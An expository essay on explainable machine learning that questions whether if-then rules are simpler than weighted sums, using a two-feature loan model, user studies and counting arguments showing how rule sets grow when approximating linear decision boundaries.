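# Rule-based explanations: the argument from simplicity, and when rules overcomplicate a linear decision boundary

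## Rules, trees and weighted sums

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". When a lender or a hospital relies on one, somebody usually has to explain its answers. A rule-based explanation does this with short if-then statements, such as "if debt is below 0.5 and savings are above 0.5, approve". The main alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each property of the case by a number, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Many researchers hold that rules are easier to understand. But some classifiers let one property offset another, and a set of rules that closely reproduces their answers can be far longer than the weighted sum it replaces.

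In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that researchers recognise only three kinds of model as understandable to people: decision trees, rules and linear models.

### One loan model, written four ways

A lender's model uses two features (measured properties) of each applicant, savings and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of the two. The model approves a loan if savings exceed debt and rejects it otherwise.

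As a weighted sum it reads:

(1 × savings) + (−1 × debt) > 0

Savings have a weight of 1, debt has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 0. An applicant with savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3 scores 0.5 and gets the loan. An applicant with savings of 0.6 and debt of 0.7 scores −0.1 and is refused. A model of this form is a linear classifier, in which features trade off at a fixed rate. Here, an extra 0.1 of savings always makes up for an extra 0.1 of debt, however rich or indebted the applicant is.

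The same model can be drawn as a square with savings along the bottom and debt up the side, so that each applicant is a point. The points where savings equal debt form the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The model approves applicants below the diagonal and refuses those above it. This diagonal is the decision boundary, the set of points where the answer changes. The boundary of a linear classifier is always a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent with more.

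A condition compares one feature with one number, such as "savings above 0.5". A rule joins conditions with "and" and gives an answer when they all hold, such as "if savings are above 0.5 and debt is below 0.5, approve". This rule is correct, since anyone who meets both conditions has more savings than debt. But it is incomplete, because an applicant with savings of 0.9 and debt of 0.6 also gets the loan, and the rule doesn't cover that case.

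The gap comes from the shape of rules. "Savings above 0.5" selects everything to the right of a vertical line, "debt below 0.5" selects everything under a horizontal one, and "and" selects the overlap, which is the bottom right quarter of the square. A condition on a single feature cannot produce a slanted edge, so a rule over numerical features always describes a rectangle with its sides parallel to the axes, or, with more features, a box. If the rule leaves a feature out, the box runs the full length of that feature's scale. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), a proposal for documenting opaque models, represents its rules as such boxes, and the number of features a box restricts determines the rule's length.

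The fourth form is a decision tree, a branching series of conditions. One small tree for the loan model first checks whether savings are above 0.5. If they are, it approves the loan when debt is below 0.75 and refuses it otherwise. If they are not, the debt threshold is 0.25 instead. Each of the tree's four end points, or leaves, holds an answer, and the path from the top to any leaf is a rule with two conditions.

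Every split in that tree is axis-parallel, meaning it tests a single feature. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, studied trees whose splits test a weighted sum of several features. They called these splits oblique because they cut the space at a slant, and noted that an axis-parallel split is an oblique split with all but one of the weights set to zero. With oblique splits, the tree for the loan model needs only one question, "is savings minus debt above 0?", and two leaves. This tree matches the model exactly, but only because its split tests the model's own weighted sum.

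### Rule sets that overlap or leave gaps

A rule set is a group of rules that together describe a model's behaviour. A tree is an unusually tidy rule set because each case follows exactly one path through it, so exactly one rule applies to each case (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025, *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*).

Rules written or learned separately can conflict or leave some cases uncovered. Suppose the lender explains the model with the rules "if savings are above 0.5, approve" and "if debt is above 0.5, refuse". The rules conflict for an applicant with savings of 0.9 and debt of 0.6, and neither applies to an applicant with savings of 0.3 and debt of 0.2. A rule set therefore needs a way to resolve conflicts and a default answer for cases that no rule covers. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues,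 2017) resolves conflicts in favour of the rule that agrees with the model more often, and its default is the model's most common answer among the uncovered cases. Neither method helps much here, because the two loan rules agree with the model equally often, and the model approves half of the uncovered applicants and refuses the other half.

### Surrogates and fidelity

The weighted sum above is the lender's model, so printing it explains every answer exactly. The four-leaf tree is a surrogate, a model that someone fits to imitate another model in order to explain it. A surrogate is normally simpler than the original, which is usually something like a neural network, but here the original is only one line long. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, draw the same distinction between models that are transparent by design, which supply an exact account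 of their own logic, and explanations added after training, which are approximations and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

A model that serves as its own explanation can still be hard to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, trained a loan-default classifier that is a single equation, a product of 42 features each raised to a fitted power. The equation is fully visible but cumbersome to inspect or pass on, so they reduced it to a rule about which of seven features are high and which are low. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, count any classifier with a very large number of features as a black box, even a linear one. One of their examples is a model that predicts personality from 55,814 Facebook pages. The average user had liked 170 of them, so a reader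 given a list of the pages with the heaviest weights learns nothing about most of the people the model classifies.

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation, such as a surrogate, reproduces the answers or the ranking of the model it explains. The loan tree gives the same answer as the model for 87.5% of applicants. The two disagree in four triangles along the diagonal, each covering 1/32 of the square.

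Fidelity, which measures how well an explanation agrees with a model, is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares the model with the world. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used both in one experiment in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained a small neural network to grade wines, and its accuracy was 85%, meaning it matched the recorded quality of 85% of the wines in the test data. They then explained the network to volunteers with either a tree or a weighted sum, and chose the wines so that each explanation had a fidelity of 90%, meaning it agreed with the network on 90% of them. The fidelity figure doesn't depend on whether the network graded those wines correctly.

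Fidelity can be measured by how well an explanation reproduces a classifier's ranking of cases, as well as its answers. Many classifiers produce a score before they produce a yes or no, and a lender may care mostly about which applicants are riskier than others. Lumadjeng and colleagues therefore measure fidelity with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two scores put pairs of cases in the same order. Two models can rank cases identically and still give different answers. If the lender raises the threshold from 0 to 0.2, so that savings must exceed debt by at least 0.2, the ranking of applicants stays the same, but 18% of them get a different answer.

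A single rule can be measured by its coverage, the share of cases to which it applies, and its precision, the share of those cases for which the model gives the rule's answer. "If savings are above 0.5, approve" has a coverage of 50% and a precision of 75%. Adding "and debt is below 0.5" halves the coverage to 25% and raises the precision to 100%. Rule-finding programs typically make this trade-off. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes one popular method that adds conditions one at a time, making the rule more reliable but applicable to fewer cases.

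The four rules in the loan tree compare as follows.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.75: approve | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Savings above 0.5 and debt 0.75 or more: refuse | 12.5% | 75% |
| Savings 0.5 or less and debt below 0.25: approve | 12.5% | 75% |
| Savings 0.5 or less and debt 0.25 or more: refuse | 37.5% | 91.7% |

Because each applicant falls under exactly one rule, the tree's fidelity is the average of the four rules' precisions, weighted by coverage. High precision in a single rule doesn't guarantee high fidelity. The rule "savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.5" is never wrong, but it covers only half of the applicants the model approves. If the explanation predicts "refuse" for everyone else, its fidelity is 75%, well below the tree's, even though every rule in the tree makes mistakes.

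### Explaining one decision

The explanations so far have had to account for the whole model, but an applicant who asks about one decision needs less. For savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3, "your savings were above 0.5 and your debt was below 0.5" is a complete answer, even though the rule is irrelevant to most other people. A weighted sum can also explain one decision as a list of contributions, such as "savings added 0.8 and debt subtracted 0.3".

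*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known method for finding such rules. The method generates variants of one case and runs the model on them. A rule qualifies if the model repeats its original answer on at least a set share of the variants that satisfy the rule, 95% in the paper's examples. If several rules qualify, the method picks the one that covers the most cases. For a model that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, one rule for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or less. For scores in the middle of the range, the rule needed a second condition. The model predicted a good loan if the score was between 649 and 699 and the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000.

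Coverage and precision can differ greatly depending on where the variants come from. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw them from a set of existing records, whereas Yu and colleagues' definition uses variants near the case in question. For the applicant with savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3, people within 0.2 of those figures on each feature all have savings of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.5. Among them, the rule "if savings are above 0.5, approve" has 100% coverage and 100% precision. Over the whole square, the same rule has 50% coverage and 75% precision, so someone who took it for the lender's general policy would be wrong about a quarter of the people it covers.

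### How large is an explanation?

The case for rules depends on their being short, so it matters how their length is measured. For rule sets, Lakkaraju and colleagues count the rules, the conditions in the longest rule and the total conditions. For trees, the usual measures are the number of leaves, the number of nodes (leaves and splits together) and the depth, which is the number of splits on the longest path. For weighted sums, the usual measure is the number of non-zero weights, because a zero weight removes its feature from the sum.

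Even within one format, a model's size depends on how it is measured. The loan tree has a depth of 2, three splits, four leaves and seven nodes. Written as rules, it has eight conditions. The Lending Club rule has two conditions if an interval such as "between 649 and 699" counts as one, and four if each comparison counts separately. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) acknowledges that there is no standard notion of size within a family of models, let alone across families.

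Model size is even harder to compare across formats. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports a "model size" for every method it tests, but this counts coefficients in a linear classifier, leaves in a tree and rules in a rule set. By this measure, the loan model has size 2 as a sum and size 4 as a tree. *HiPaR* (2021) tries a common unit, the "element", which is either a condition or a non-zero coefficient. This gives the sum a size of 2 and the tree a size of 3. Rawshan and colleagues needed to pair the formats for their experiment, so they matched a tree of depth 2 with three weights and a tree of depth 3 with six. These conventions are reasonable, but a tree of depth 3 is not inherently equivalent to six weights. Billa and colleagues compare size only within a format, linear models with linear models and trees with trees.

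That caution seems right, because conditions and weights take different kinds of work to read. A condition takes one comparison, while a weight takes a multiplication and an addition. That arithmetic is trivial when the weights are 1 and −1 and much less so when they are 0.37 and −1.42, though the number of weights is the same. Murthy and colleagues make a similar point about their oblique trees, which may have fewer leaves than axis-parallel ones but contain more information, since each test is more complicated. The work also depends on the reader's task. Predicting the answer for one applicant takes only two comparisons in the loan tree, whereas a weighted sum requires using every weight. Understanding the lender's whole policy from the tree requires all four leaves and some idea of how they fit together.

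The two loan explanations also differ in accuracy. The weighted sum is exact with two weights, while the four-leaf tree is wrong about one applicant in eight. Adding leaves would reduce the tree's error but never eliminate it. The size of a tree or rule set that approximates a slanted boundary therefore depends on the fidelity required.

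## Why short rules are thought the easiest explanation to understand

People who prefer rules to weighted sums usually argue that rules read like ordinary language and that everybody already knows how to follow an "if". This argument combines five separate claims about what a reader can do with a rule.

1. The reader can check each condition alone.
2. Checking takes no arithmetic, and the features need no common unit.
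3. The reader can ignore any feature that the rule leaves out.
4. The conditions show which cases the rule applies to.
5. The thresholds show what would have to change for the answer to change.

Suppose the lender adds a third feature, income, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model becomes:

(0.4 × savings) − (0.7 × debt) + (0.3 × income) > 0

An applicant has savings of 0.8, debt of 0.3 and income of 0.5. Getting the answer from the weighted sum takes three multiplications (giving 0.32, 0.21 and 0.15), a subtraction, an addition, and a comparison of the total, 0.26, with 0. The rule "if savings are above 0.5, debt is below 0.4 and income is above 0.3, approve" gives the same answer after three comparisons. Some applicants need fewer, because one failed condition shows that the rule doesn't apply. Whenever the rule does apply, its answer is correct, because someone exactly on all three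 thresholds would score 0.01 and everyone the rule covers scores more than that.

Units matter more with real data. A sum that combines age in years with blood pressure needs weights that convert one into the other, and most readers have no feel for that conversion. A rule compares each feature with a number on its own scale. If the lender starts recording income on a logarithmic scale, the rule works as before once one threshold is restated, but no change of weights would make the sum exact again.

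### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2005) called the weighted-sum explanation "completely non-intuitive to human experts" in *System and method for feature identification in digital images*, a patent application for a way of turning linear classifiers into rules. They wrote that people are more comfortable with boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes, but cited no test of this on readers. They also had a commercial reason to want rules, since their software read medical images and, by their account, US regulators had hinted at lighter trials for systems that could explain their conclusions.

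More recently, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues similarly described their short logical formulas as "immediately human interpretable" in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) argues that if-then rules suit people because they already reason by modus ponens, in which someone who knows "if A then B" and learns that A is true concludes B. But modus ponens applies just as well to a linear classifier stated as "if the weighted sum is above 0, approve", so any advantage of rules must come from conditions that are easier to check.

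Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Decision Rules* calls rules "probably the most interpretable" of the interpretable models, but only if the features are meaningful to the reader and there are few rules, each with at most about three conditions. The rules must also either never overlap or form a decision list, which the reader follows from the top until a rule applies. Quoting Molnar without these limits makes his claim about small rule sets seem to cover rule sets in general.

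Alex Freitas took a more cautious position in a 2014 paper on comprehensible classification models. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, say that he reviews the many studies that define interpretability by model size and argues for considering other measures too. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that Freitas compared several types of classifier and found several drawbacks to using size as the only measure. On that view, a short rule may well be easy to understand, but its shortness alone doesn't show that it is.

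Johannes Fürnkranz, who co-wrote a textbook on rule learning, thinks some of his colleagues take it for granted that rules are interpretable. In the slides *Interpretable rule learning* (2024), he bluntly sums up their attitude as "If we learn rules, then we are interpretable".

### How the claims hold up for a single rule

A reader can check each condition in a rule without arithmetic or knowledge of the other conditions, but needs both to understand why a threshold is where it is. In the three-feature rule, savings of 0.5 are enough only because the rule also caps debt at 0.4. If it allowed debt up to 0.5, savings would have to be above 0.65. Whoever wrote the rule made this trade-off in advance, and the reader sees only the resulting thresholds. These are enough for applying the rule, but less helpful for understanding the lender's policy.

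A rule can also leave out features that the model uses. The rule "if savings are above 0.7 and debt is below 0.4, approve" is always right, whatever the applicant's income, so anyone it covers can ignore income. It can omit income because it requires more savings, which reduces its coverage from 14% to 12% if applicants are spread evenly. The model still uses income, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the lender doesn't care about it. Molnar counts the omission of irrelevant features as a strength of rules, because a linear model gives every feature a weight by default. That is a fair point against a sum with forty weights, but a sum can also drop a feature by giving it a weight of zero.

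The claim that a rule's conditions show where it applies has better support, at least when rules are compared with LIME. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near that case. The sum may be a poor guide further away, and it doesn't show where it stops working. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) compared LIME's sums with "anchor" rules on two datasets, one of them about hospital readmissions. At any given level of coverage, the rules had higher precision. The paper names clear coverage as one of the rules' main advantages, though the readers in its experiments were simulated. A weighted sum that is itself the lender's model applies to everybody, so readers don't need to know where it stops working.

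Knowing where a rule applies is also less useful when it applies to hardly anyone. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) warns that anchor rules can become complicated, or cover very few cases, close to the decision boundary. For example, the original loan model approves whenever savings exceed debt. The rule "savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.5" covers a quarter of all applicants, but it excludes an applicant with savings of 0.95 and debt of 0.93. The widest rule that covers this applicant and is never wrong is "savings above 0.93 and debt at most 0.93", which covers 6.5% of applicants. Allowing some errors would widen it. Under Yu and colleagues' formal definition, an anchor only has to reach the required precision with a chosen probability, so its stated scope is somewhat uncertain anyway.

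The claim about thresholds is the weakest of the five when the rules are a surrogate. Take an applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, whom the loan model refuses. The four-leaf tree that approximates the model also refuses, because savings are at most 0.5 and debt is at least 0.25. The tree approves people with savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.75, so it suggests raising savings above 0.5. The applicant raises them to 0.55, and the model refuses again, because 0.55 is still less than 0.6. The weighted sum correctly shows that the applicant was 0.2 short at the start and needed slightly more than that in extra savings, lower debt or a mixture.

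A defender of rules can reply that this objection applies only to surrogates. If the tree were the lender's actual model, savings of 0.55 would have been enough. That's correct, and it is a good reason to check whether a set of rules is the model or an imitation of it before using its thresholds as advice.

### From one rule to a rule set

All five claims are about one rule, so they don't show that a rule-based description of the whole model is easy to understand. Many arguments for rule-based explanation reach this conclusion without a further step. Each rule in a set may be short even when the set is very long, and a reader has to understand the whole set to know how the model behaves.

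Molnar gives a good example, though he says he dislikes it. A standard rule-learning program was used to predict whether a day's bicycle rentals would fall into the lowest, highest or one of two middle bands. It produced a decision list of nine rules and a default. The nine rules contain 28 conditions in total, and four of them exceed Molnar's own limit of three conditions per rule. Eight of the nine test the number of rentals two days earlier. That number has a linear relationship with the day's rentals, and Molnar says rules represent linear relationships poorly. The program therefore repeatedly split the earlier count into overlapping intervals and added conditions on temperature, humidity or season.

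The individual rules in that list are readable, but several of the five claims fail for them. The ninth rule, taken alone, predicts the lowest band when the earlier count was between 2,710 and 3,351. But a mild day with good weather and an earlier count of 3,000 never reaches the ninth rule, because the fourth has already assigned that day to the band above. The reader must therefore check that none of the first eight rules applies before using the ninth, which means considering the weather even though the ninth rule doesn't mention it.

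An unordered rule set avoids this dependence on position. According to Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found in 2016 that people described parts of a model's decision boundary faster and more accurately from unordered rule sets than from lists. But readers have to learn how to resolve conflicts when rules overlap, and avoiding overlap may require more rules.

Rule sets can also grow quickly, even for ideas that take one sentence to state. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an even number of five yes-or-no features are true. A flat rule set needs 16 rules with five conditions each, one for every combination that gives "yes". Each rule is easy to follow, but a reader might still miss the pattern after reading all 16 and would almost certainly miss it after reading only three.

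The best reply is that a reader asking about one decision doesn't need the whole rule set. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the full set can describe the model while the one matching rule explains the case, and that single rules are often easier to grasp than the complete set. This defends rules as explanations of individual decisions, but it is little help to a regulator or bank manager who has to judge the whole policy. It also means giving up the general claim that rule-based models are easy to understand.

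### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the assumption on crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They made pairs of rules that covered about the same number of examples but differed in length, and asked which rule was more plausible, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic deaths by country and film ratings. The researchers chose subjects on which people have some common sense but can't reliably tell whether a given rule is true.

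The five experiments produced 2,958 judgments from 390 people. The basic comparison of long and short rules uses 1,002 of those judgments. Its results appear below as Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive here when people favoured the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Tau | Tau after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
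| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People showed no preference for shorter rules on any subject. Length made no detectable difference for traffic deaths or films. People leaned modestly towards the longer rule for cities and more clearly for mushrooms, although the mushroom result comes from only ten pairs.

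People may have favoured longer rules partly because they misread "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word adds one group to another, so someone who reads a rule the same way will think an extra condition makes it cover more. The researchers therefore ran the pairs again with new participants, who first had to pass questions that included rules with contradictory conditions. They reported the correlations only for cities and mushrooms, the two subjects on which people had favoured longer rules. The preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

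The failure rates on that entry quiz seem to me more damaging to the simplicity argument than the preferences are.

The share of would-be participants who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms when the questions about "and" were included. Every rule with more than one condition depends on that word, and a large share of ordinary readers apparently could not be relied on to read it as the rule's author meant it.

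In another of the experiments, people largely ignored how many cases a rule covered, even when they were shown the number. The researchers gave them pairs of film rules with each rule's coverage and precision. In one pair, "English-language films are bad" was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%), while "English-language films released in 2010 are bad" was correct for 29 of 55 (53%). Across the pairs, preferences correlated with precision (a tau of 0.24) but showed no detectable correlation with coverage (−0.08).

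Defenders of short rules have a solid answer to the main result, because the crowd study measured which rule people found convincing and didn't ask anyone to apply one. Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when using it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is very easy to use, but a longer description with tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a better picture of the animal. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. The crowd study therefore casts doubt on the assumption that people accept an explanation more readily because it is short, but it gives no reason to think that long rules are easier to follow.

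Interviews suggest that people accept rules only within a narrow range of lengths. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 lay people printed mock-ups of explanations for four tasks, such as estimating a house price or identifying a bird. One participant described the rules as "like human explanation", and several thought they showed the logic of the decision. The rules became much less appealing as they grew longer, but another participant complained that a short rule for a bird was so broad that it would fit many other species. Some people thought the rules were instructions that a human had given the system, and a number found even a decision tree with two features confusing.

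### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two experiments by overlapping teams measured how people used explanations rather than which ones they preferred. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave people a rule set, a case and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed. Lage and colleagues used the same task, and also asked people to predict the system's answer, which is called forward simulation, and to judge whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one feature of the case changed. Both teams used rules about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

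The teams varied the rule sets in several ways and estimated how many extra seconds each addition required. The ranges below cover the meal and medicine versions.

| Addition to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in a rule's answer | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
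| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". Intermediate concepts added the most time in both studies. Repetition added little, and in the later study its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies' estimates of the time added by each line differ by a factor of about three, so neither is very reliable as a constant.

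People were roughly 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled a combination out in place than when it had its own name and definition, even though this made the lines longer. Both teams had expected the named concepts to help. The finding raises doubts about using named concepts to shrink a large rule set. Fürnkranz and colleagues show that three named concepts cut the 16 rules of the even-number example to eight. They argue that the result is much easier to comprehend, but concede that they know of no psychological work supporting this. The alien experiments suggest that readers may need extra time for the definitions even though there are fewer lines, though the effect might differ for concepts they already know.

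Defenders of rules can point out that a few extra rules do little harm, because people scan for the rule that matches and skip the rest. In both studies, complexity affected accuracy much less than response time. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first, which probably led them to answer harder questions more slowly rather than make more mistakes.

The conditions favoured rules in other ways. Participants looked for words such as "weekend" or "coughing", which were shown in colour, and had no numerical thresholds to compare. Lage and colleagues also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of their 900 recruits. Some of those excluded may have been rushing to collect their payment, but the researchers thought they probably failed because the tasks were hard for lay people. Even the remaining participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer on questions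 about a changed case than on forward simulation, and made more mistakes. This result gives little support to the claim that rules make it easy to see what would change the answer.

The largest rule sets in these experiments had about ten lines. Lage and colleagues take it as obvious that 5,000 rules would be much harder to work with than five, but neither study tested even fifty. If each line still added one second to the response time, 500 rules would add more than eight minutes to every question, and readers would probably give up well before then.

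## Counting the rules a linear boundary needs

The two-feature loan model can require a rule set with 500 lines, because a tree that disagrees with the model about only one applicant in a thousand needs at least 500 leaves. How quickly the count grows depends on how many features have substantial weight and how much error the reader will accept, where error is the share of applicants for whom the explanation and the model give different answers.

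### A staircase along the diagonal

The four-leaf tree for the loan model divides the square of applicants into two vertical strips at savings of 0.5, then splits each strip once on debt. If the lender instead uses k strips of equal width, the diagonal rises by 1/k across each strip. The best split is halfway up that rise, with approval below it and refusal above. Together, the splits form a staircase that follows the diagonal.

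In each strip the tree is wrong about two small triangles, one on either side of the diagonal. A triangle has two perpendicular sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). The k strips contain 2k triangles, which gives

error = 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

With two strips this is the 12.5% error of the four-leaf tree. Smaller errors take more strips, and each strip adds two leaves.

| Error | Strips | Leaves in the tree | Weights in the sum |
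|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 500 | 2 |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves, while the exact weighted sum stays at two weights.

No arrangement of splits can improve on these numbers. In any tree with L leaves, each leaf is a box, and together the leaves fill the square, so they divide the diagonal among them. Suppose one leaf contains the stretch of diagonal from 0.3 to 0.5. Its box must include every level of savings and every level of debt in that range, so it contains the whole small square around that stretch. The model approves half of the small square and refuses the other half, but the leaf gives only one answer, so it is wrong about at least half of the small square.

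In general, a leaf that contains a stretch of width s has an error of at least s²/2. The widths of all the stretches add up to 1, and a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal. The best a tree can do is therefore to give each leaf a stretch of width 1/L:

error ≥ L × (1/2) × (1/L)² = 1/(2L)

The staircase has 2k leaves and an error of 1/(4k), which equals this minimum. So 10, 50 and 500 are the smallest possible numbers of leaves for those errors, whatever program builds the tree.

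A better search may do little to reduce the number of splits. In an example from *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. II* (He, 2025), the data came from three curved boundaries. One program chose its splits greedily and another searched for the best axis-parallel tree, but both produced trees with 15 splits. The paper's own method, which allows curved splits, used three.

Overlapping rules help somewhat. The lender can list only the rules for approval and refuse everyone else. Each rule then has the form "savings above a and debt below b". A set of m such rules divides the diagonal into at most 2m + 1 stretches, some inside the rules and some outside, and the argument about small squares gives a minimum error of 1/(4m + 2). Five rules are enough for 5% error, 25 for 1% and 250 for 0.1%. The number of rules is half the number of leaves, but it still doubles each time the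 error halves.

A single decision is still easy to look up. None of the 250 approval rules has more than two conditions, and an applicant can find the right leaf in the 500-leaf tree with at most nine comparisons.

These counts assume that applicants are spread evenly over the square. If few applicants are close to the diagonal, a coarse staircase gets fewer applicants wrong, so the count for a real model also depends on its margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest data points.

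### Adding features

Suppose the lender also considers income and approves a loan if debt is below the average of savings and income. The boundary is a tilted plane inside a cube. To approximate it with a staircase, the lender divides savings and income into k intervals each, which makes k² columns, and splits each column once on debt. The resulting tree has 2k² leaves and an error of 1/(6k). If the average also includes a fourth feature, such as time in the current job, the tree has 2k³ leaves and an error of about 0.135/k.

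| Error | Two features | Three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 32 | 54 |
| 1% | 50 | 578 | 5,488 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 55,778 | 5,030,912 |

Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of leaves by 10 with two features, by about 100 with three, and by about 1,000 with four.

Dividing the feature space into a grid explains this pattern. *Minimax-Optimal Classification with Dyadic Decision Trees* (Scott and Nowak, 2004) splits the range of each of d features into m equal intervals, which makes m^d cells. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so it passes through only about m^(d−1) of them. On a 16 by 16 grid, for example, the diagonal of the loan model passes through 16 of the 256 squares. A tree can correctly label every cell the boundary doesn't cross. Each cell takes up 1/m^d of the space, so even if the tree misclassified every point in the crossed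 cells, its error would be at most a constant divided by m.

Scott and Nowak also show that the tree doesn't need a separate leaf for every cell. It can cover the areas far from the boundary with a few large leaves and save its small ones for the boundary itself, so the number of leaves grows roughly like m^(d−1). Since the error shrinks like 1/m, the count for a fixed number of features grows like

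(1/error)^(d−1)

The argument about small squares also applies here. If every feature has substantial weight, a leaf that contains a patch of boundary about r across must misclassify a volume of at least roughly r^d. If L leaves share the boundary, the typical patch is about 1/L^(1/(d−1)) across, and adding up the errors gives the same power as before. A better tree could therefore reduce the numbers in the table by a constant factor, but with four features, cutting the error tenfold would still require about a thousand times as many leaves.

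The formula describes what happens as the error shrinks while the number of features stays the same, so putting a large d into it does not show that every model with many features needs a huge number of rules. In the 5% row of the table, the count only rises from 10 to 54. An average of several features varies less than any one of them, so coarse rules match the model for most applicants. If the lender compares debt with the average of 22 other features, the single condition "debt below 0.5" agrees with the model for about 95% of applicants.

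### When a weight is close to zero

In that last model, each of the other 22 features has a weight only 1/22 as large as the weight on debt. Small weights like these reduce the number of rules, and the effect is easiest to see with two features. Suppose the lender approves a loan when

savings − (0.1 × debt) > 0.45

The boundary is now almost vertical, running from savings of 0.45 for an applicant without debt to 0.55 for one with the maximum debt. The condition "savings above 0.5" ignores debt but classifies 97.5% of applicants correctly. Getting the error below 1% takes six leaves, compared with 50 when the two features had equal weight. In general, if savings have a weight of 1 and debt has a weight of w, a tree with L leaves has an error of at least w/(2L). Reducing debt's weight to a tenth therefore reduces the number of leaves needed for the same error to roughly a tenth.

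A similar calculation shows when a feature can be left out of a larger model. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly over every combination and the largest weight is 1, then replacing a feature of weight w with its midpoint changes at most w/4 of the model's answers. For example, a ten-feature model might compare savings with debt and give each of the other eight features a weight of 0.01. Leaving out those eight features changes at most 2% of the answers. The remaining boundary is the diagonal in the square, and an 18-leaf staircase keeps the total error below 5%.

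The exponent in the growth formula therefore depends on how many features matter at the chosen error, which can be far fewer than the number in the sum. More features matter when the error target is stricter. At 0.1% error, for example, this calculation would no longer justify the lender's discarding all eight small weights.

Research on learning trees from data suggests the same thing. Scott and Nowak prove that their trees can automatically ignore irrelevant features. In *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026) study the best tree with at most L leaves when the probability of a "yes" varies smoothly within each of several regions. Their upper bound on its error falls as a power of L, and the exponent depends on the largest number of features that matter in any one region, not on the total number of features in the data. However, both results concern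 completely irrelevant features, so they don't establish how small a weight has to be before a reader can ignore it.

### Exact counts for yes-or-no features

When the features are yes-or-no instead of numerical, a rule set can match a linear classifier exactly, so we can count the rules without first choosing how much error to allow.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 3 of 5 criteria, such as having a steady job or no missed payments. A weighted sum can express this by giving each criterion a weight of 1 and requiring a total of at least 3. The obvious rule set needs 10 rules, one for each group of three criteria. For "at least k of n" criteria, it needs C(n, k) rules, the number of ways to choose k criteria from n.

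No smaller set of approval rules will work. A rule that approves an applicant who meets exactly k criteria must require all k of them. If it required only some, it would also approve a person who met only those and so fell short of k. But a rule that requires all k doesn't approve anyone who meets a different group of exactly k criteria. Each group of k criteria therefore needs its own rule.

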